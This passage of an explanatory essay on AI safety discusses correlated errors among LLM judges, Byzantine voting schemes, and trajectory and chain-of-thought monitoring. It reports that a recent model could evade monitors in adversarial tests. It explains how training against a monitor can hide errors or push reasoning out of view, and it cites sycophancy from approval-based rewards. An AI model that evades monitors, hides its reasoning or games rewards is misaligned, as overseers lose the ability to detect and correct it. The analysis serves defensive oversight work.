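GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The equivalent number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict the majority's accuracy. Adding the five small models doubled this number but made the vote less accurate than that of the original three. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group scored 71.3% and the original three scored 68.0%.

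It is unclear how much choosing models from different families helps. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised models' agreement on errors by 2 to 7 percentage points on the two leaderboards. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models with a common training lineage shared no more excess errors than unrelated models. Hossain and colleagues found a clear effect of model family in one dataset, but not the expected one in another. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that models make different errors, so developers have to measure shared errors on their own task.

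Shared errors sharply limit what voting can gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%, but voting did not always select it. Asking one model repeatedly does not solve this either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 models that estimated unknown quantities. Each model's repeated answers varied independently, so averaging would reduce that variation. But the models' average errors on each item had a correlation of about 0.65 by outlier-resistant measures, and averaging does not remove this shared error.

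### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI

In a *Byzantine* fault, a faulty part may send anything, including different messages to different partners. Computer scientists have designed protocols that let the working parts of a network agree despite such faults. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes using these protocols to combine several AI models.

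To tolerate f faulty modules, the system needs at least 3f + 1 modules, and at least 2f + 1 must agree before it acts. For one fault, this means three of four modules must agree. Any two groups of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 modules, at least one of which works. A working module does not endorse two conflicting decisions, so the system cannot commit to both.

The protocol ensures that the modules agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. In one example, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. Here deVadoss and Artzt assume that the fifth module is mistaken, but the same votes would make the car drive on even if the object were a person.

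At the correlations measured, voting among models is much less effective than it would be if their errors were independent. Suppose four models each wrongly approve 8% of dangerous commands, roughly the error rate of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges, and a command runs if at least three approve it. If their errors were independent, the system would approve 0.19% of dangerous commands. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.56 because some commands mislead every model, while errors on the others are independent. About 4.6% of dangerous commands must then mislead all four models, and the system approves 4.7%. That is lower than the 8% for a single model but about 24 times the rate for independent errors, and adding more models with the same weakness would not bring it below 4.6%.

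deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than f modules, and that modules with a shared bias could consistently agree on a bad decision. They recommend different architectures, training data and suppliers, as well as a simpler rule-based module. The evidence on language models suggests that different suppliers alone will not be enough.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems maintained consensus with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group, far beyond the classical limit of one third. This may be because each agent can check a mathematical argument for itself. But the faulty members were planted deliberately, so the experiment does not test what happens when the honest ones share a mistake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), most failures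 were instead failures to reach any decision. That is acceptable when the action can wait, as with a command to delete backups, but not when the agents are controlling a moving car.

He and Yu call the independence assumption unsafe for language models and adapt the voting to address this. Their validators use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The system accounts for estimated correlations between the validators' errors, requires stronger agreement for riskier commands and lets certain roles veto a command. In tests on simulated infrastructure changes, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with one validator to 0.3%, and the median check took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds. He and Yu tested their own prototype on their own scenarios and excluded ambiguous cases from the safety results, so the improvement may be much smaller in practice.

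Byzantine protocols therefore suit the threats they were designed for, such as an attacker taking over one of four modules, but they offer little protection against errors that all four have learned.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

Some developers now monitor a model's whole *trajectory*, the series of actions it takes in a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, the company used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's training, added trajectory monitoring, and gave users more visibility and control.

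A trajectory monitor could catch the agent that reads, compresses and publishes customer records, but it may need several steps to detect a pattern, so irreversible commands still need their own check. The failures also occurred before any public release, a period that a safety case for only the released product would not cover. Developers therefore also need an argument for training and internal use, with evidence that they can detect a problem and stop the model in time.

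Another monitor reads the model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working through a problem, which can reveal an error before the model acts. In the backup example, the agent might write that the "active" directory holds backups in progress, and a monitor could check that claim before the agent deletes anything. Gizmodo mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

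OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released to selected customers in September 2026, has made that fragility more concrete. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and its evaluations suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the joint failure formula, the remaining danger depends on both changes, and OpenAI's published findings do not show which matters more in real use.

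Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were concerned about Astra's use of *looped Transformers*, networks that pass their internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen without appearing as text. The experts feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

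### What training against a monitor does

Suppose 88% of a model's answers are correct, 10% contain an error that the monitor catches, and 2% contain an error that it misses. If developers train the model to avoid alarms, and the training only removes the answers that trigger them, the error rate falls from 12% to about 2.2%. But the monitor, which used to catch 83% of errors, now catches none, so the lack of alarms is no longer evidence that the answers are right.

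The result can be much worse if training rewards the errors that the monitor misses. Suppose the people or programs that grade the answers rate these errors highly, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such an error, relative to a correct answer, by 1.5. After ten rounds, about 57% of answers are wrong and the monitor has raised no alarm. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes highly rated answers more common. The GPT-4o update may be a mild real case, because users' approval was both a training reward and part of the test.

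Monitoring the chain of thought is vulnerable in the same way. If a grader penalises reasoning that reveals a bad plan, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or no longer writing it down. Hiding the reasoning from automated graders during training removes this direct pressure, but indirect pressure may remain because the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, and training that changes one can also change the other.

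Developers can still learn from a monitor's alarms. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that reading models' reasoning has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. If an alarm helps researchers find and fix a badly designed reward, the model no longer gains from the behaviour that triggered the alarm, whether or not a monitor can detect it. Feeding the alarm directly into the reward is riskier. Developers can also keep some monitors and test cases out of training and use them to check whether errors have really become rarer.

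### How far layers of imperfect checks help

Suppose an agent's dangerous commands have to pass three checks, each of which misses 20%. If the misses were independent, only 0.8% of the commands would get through. Now suppose that none of the checks can detect 10% of dangerous commands, and that they make independent mistakes on the rest. Each check still misses 20% overall, but about 10% of the commands pass all three. The second and third checks together halve the number of commands that get through, which is worthwhile but far less than their individual miss rates suggest. A fourth check of the same type would achieve almost nothing, while one that detected half of the commands the others cannot would bring the total down to about 5%.

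Narrower checks may help with such blind spots. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a set of specialised instructions, each covering one precise part of checking a proof. With these, smaller open models came close to frontier models and in several cases matched them. Instructions tuned on one model also improved the others. The models therefore shared many weaknesses, some of which better instructions could correct without retraining. Proofs have an unusually clear standard of correctness, so the gains may be smaller for advice or open-ended work.

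The results of Hossain and colleagues suggest a use for weaker models too. On the 400 pairs, the errors of frontier and small models correlated at only 0.07. Small models can make a majority vote less accurate, but a system could use their objections to trigger a closer look instead of counting them as votes. The false alarms would have to be tolerable, which is more likely for a few irreversible commands than for every step an agent takes.

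Some layers do not need to detect the error. In the backup example, administrators could withhold permission to delete the last restore point, or keep a copy that the agent cannot reach. Either measure would work even if every model misread the directory's name. Such limits are harder to devise for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since the harm comes from what a person does with the text. Developers then depend more on evaluations, user reports and being able to restore an earlier version quickly.
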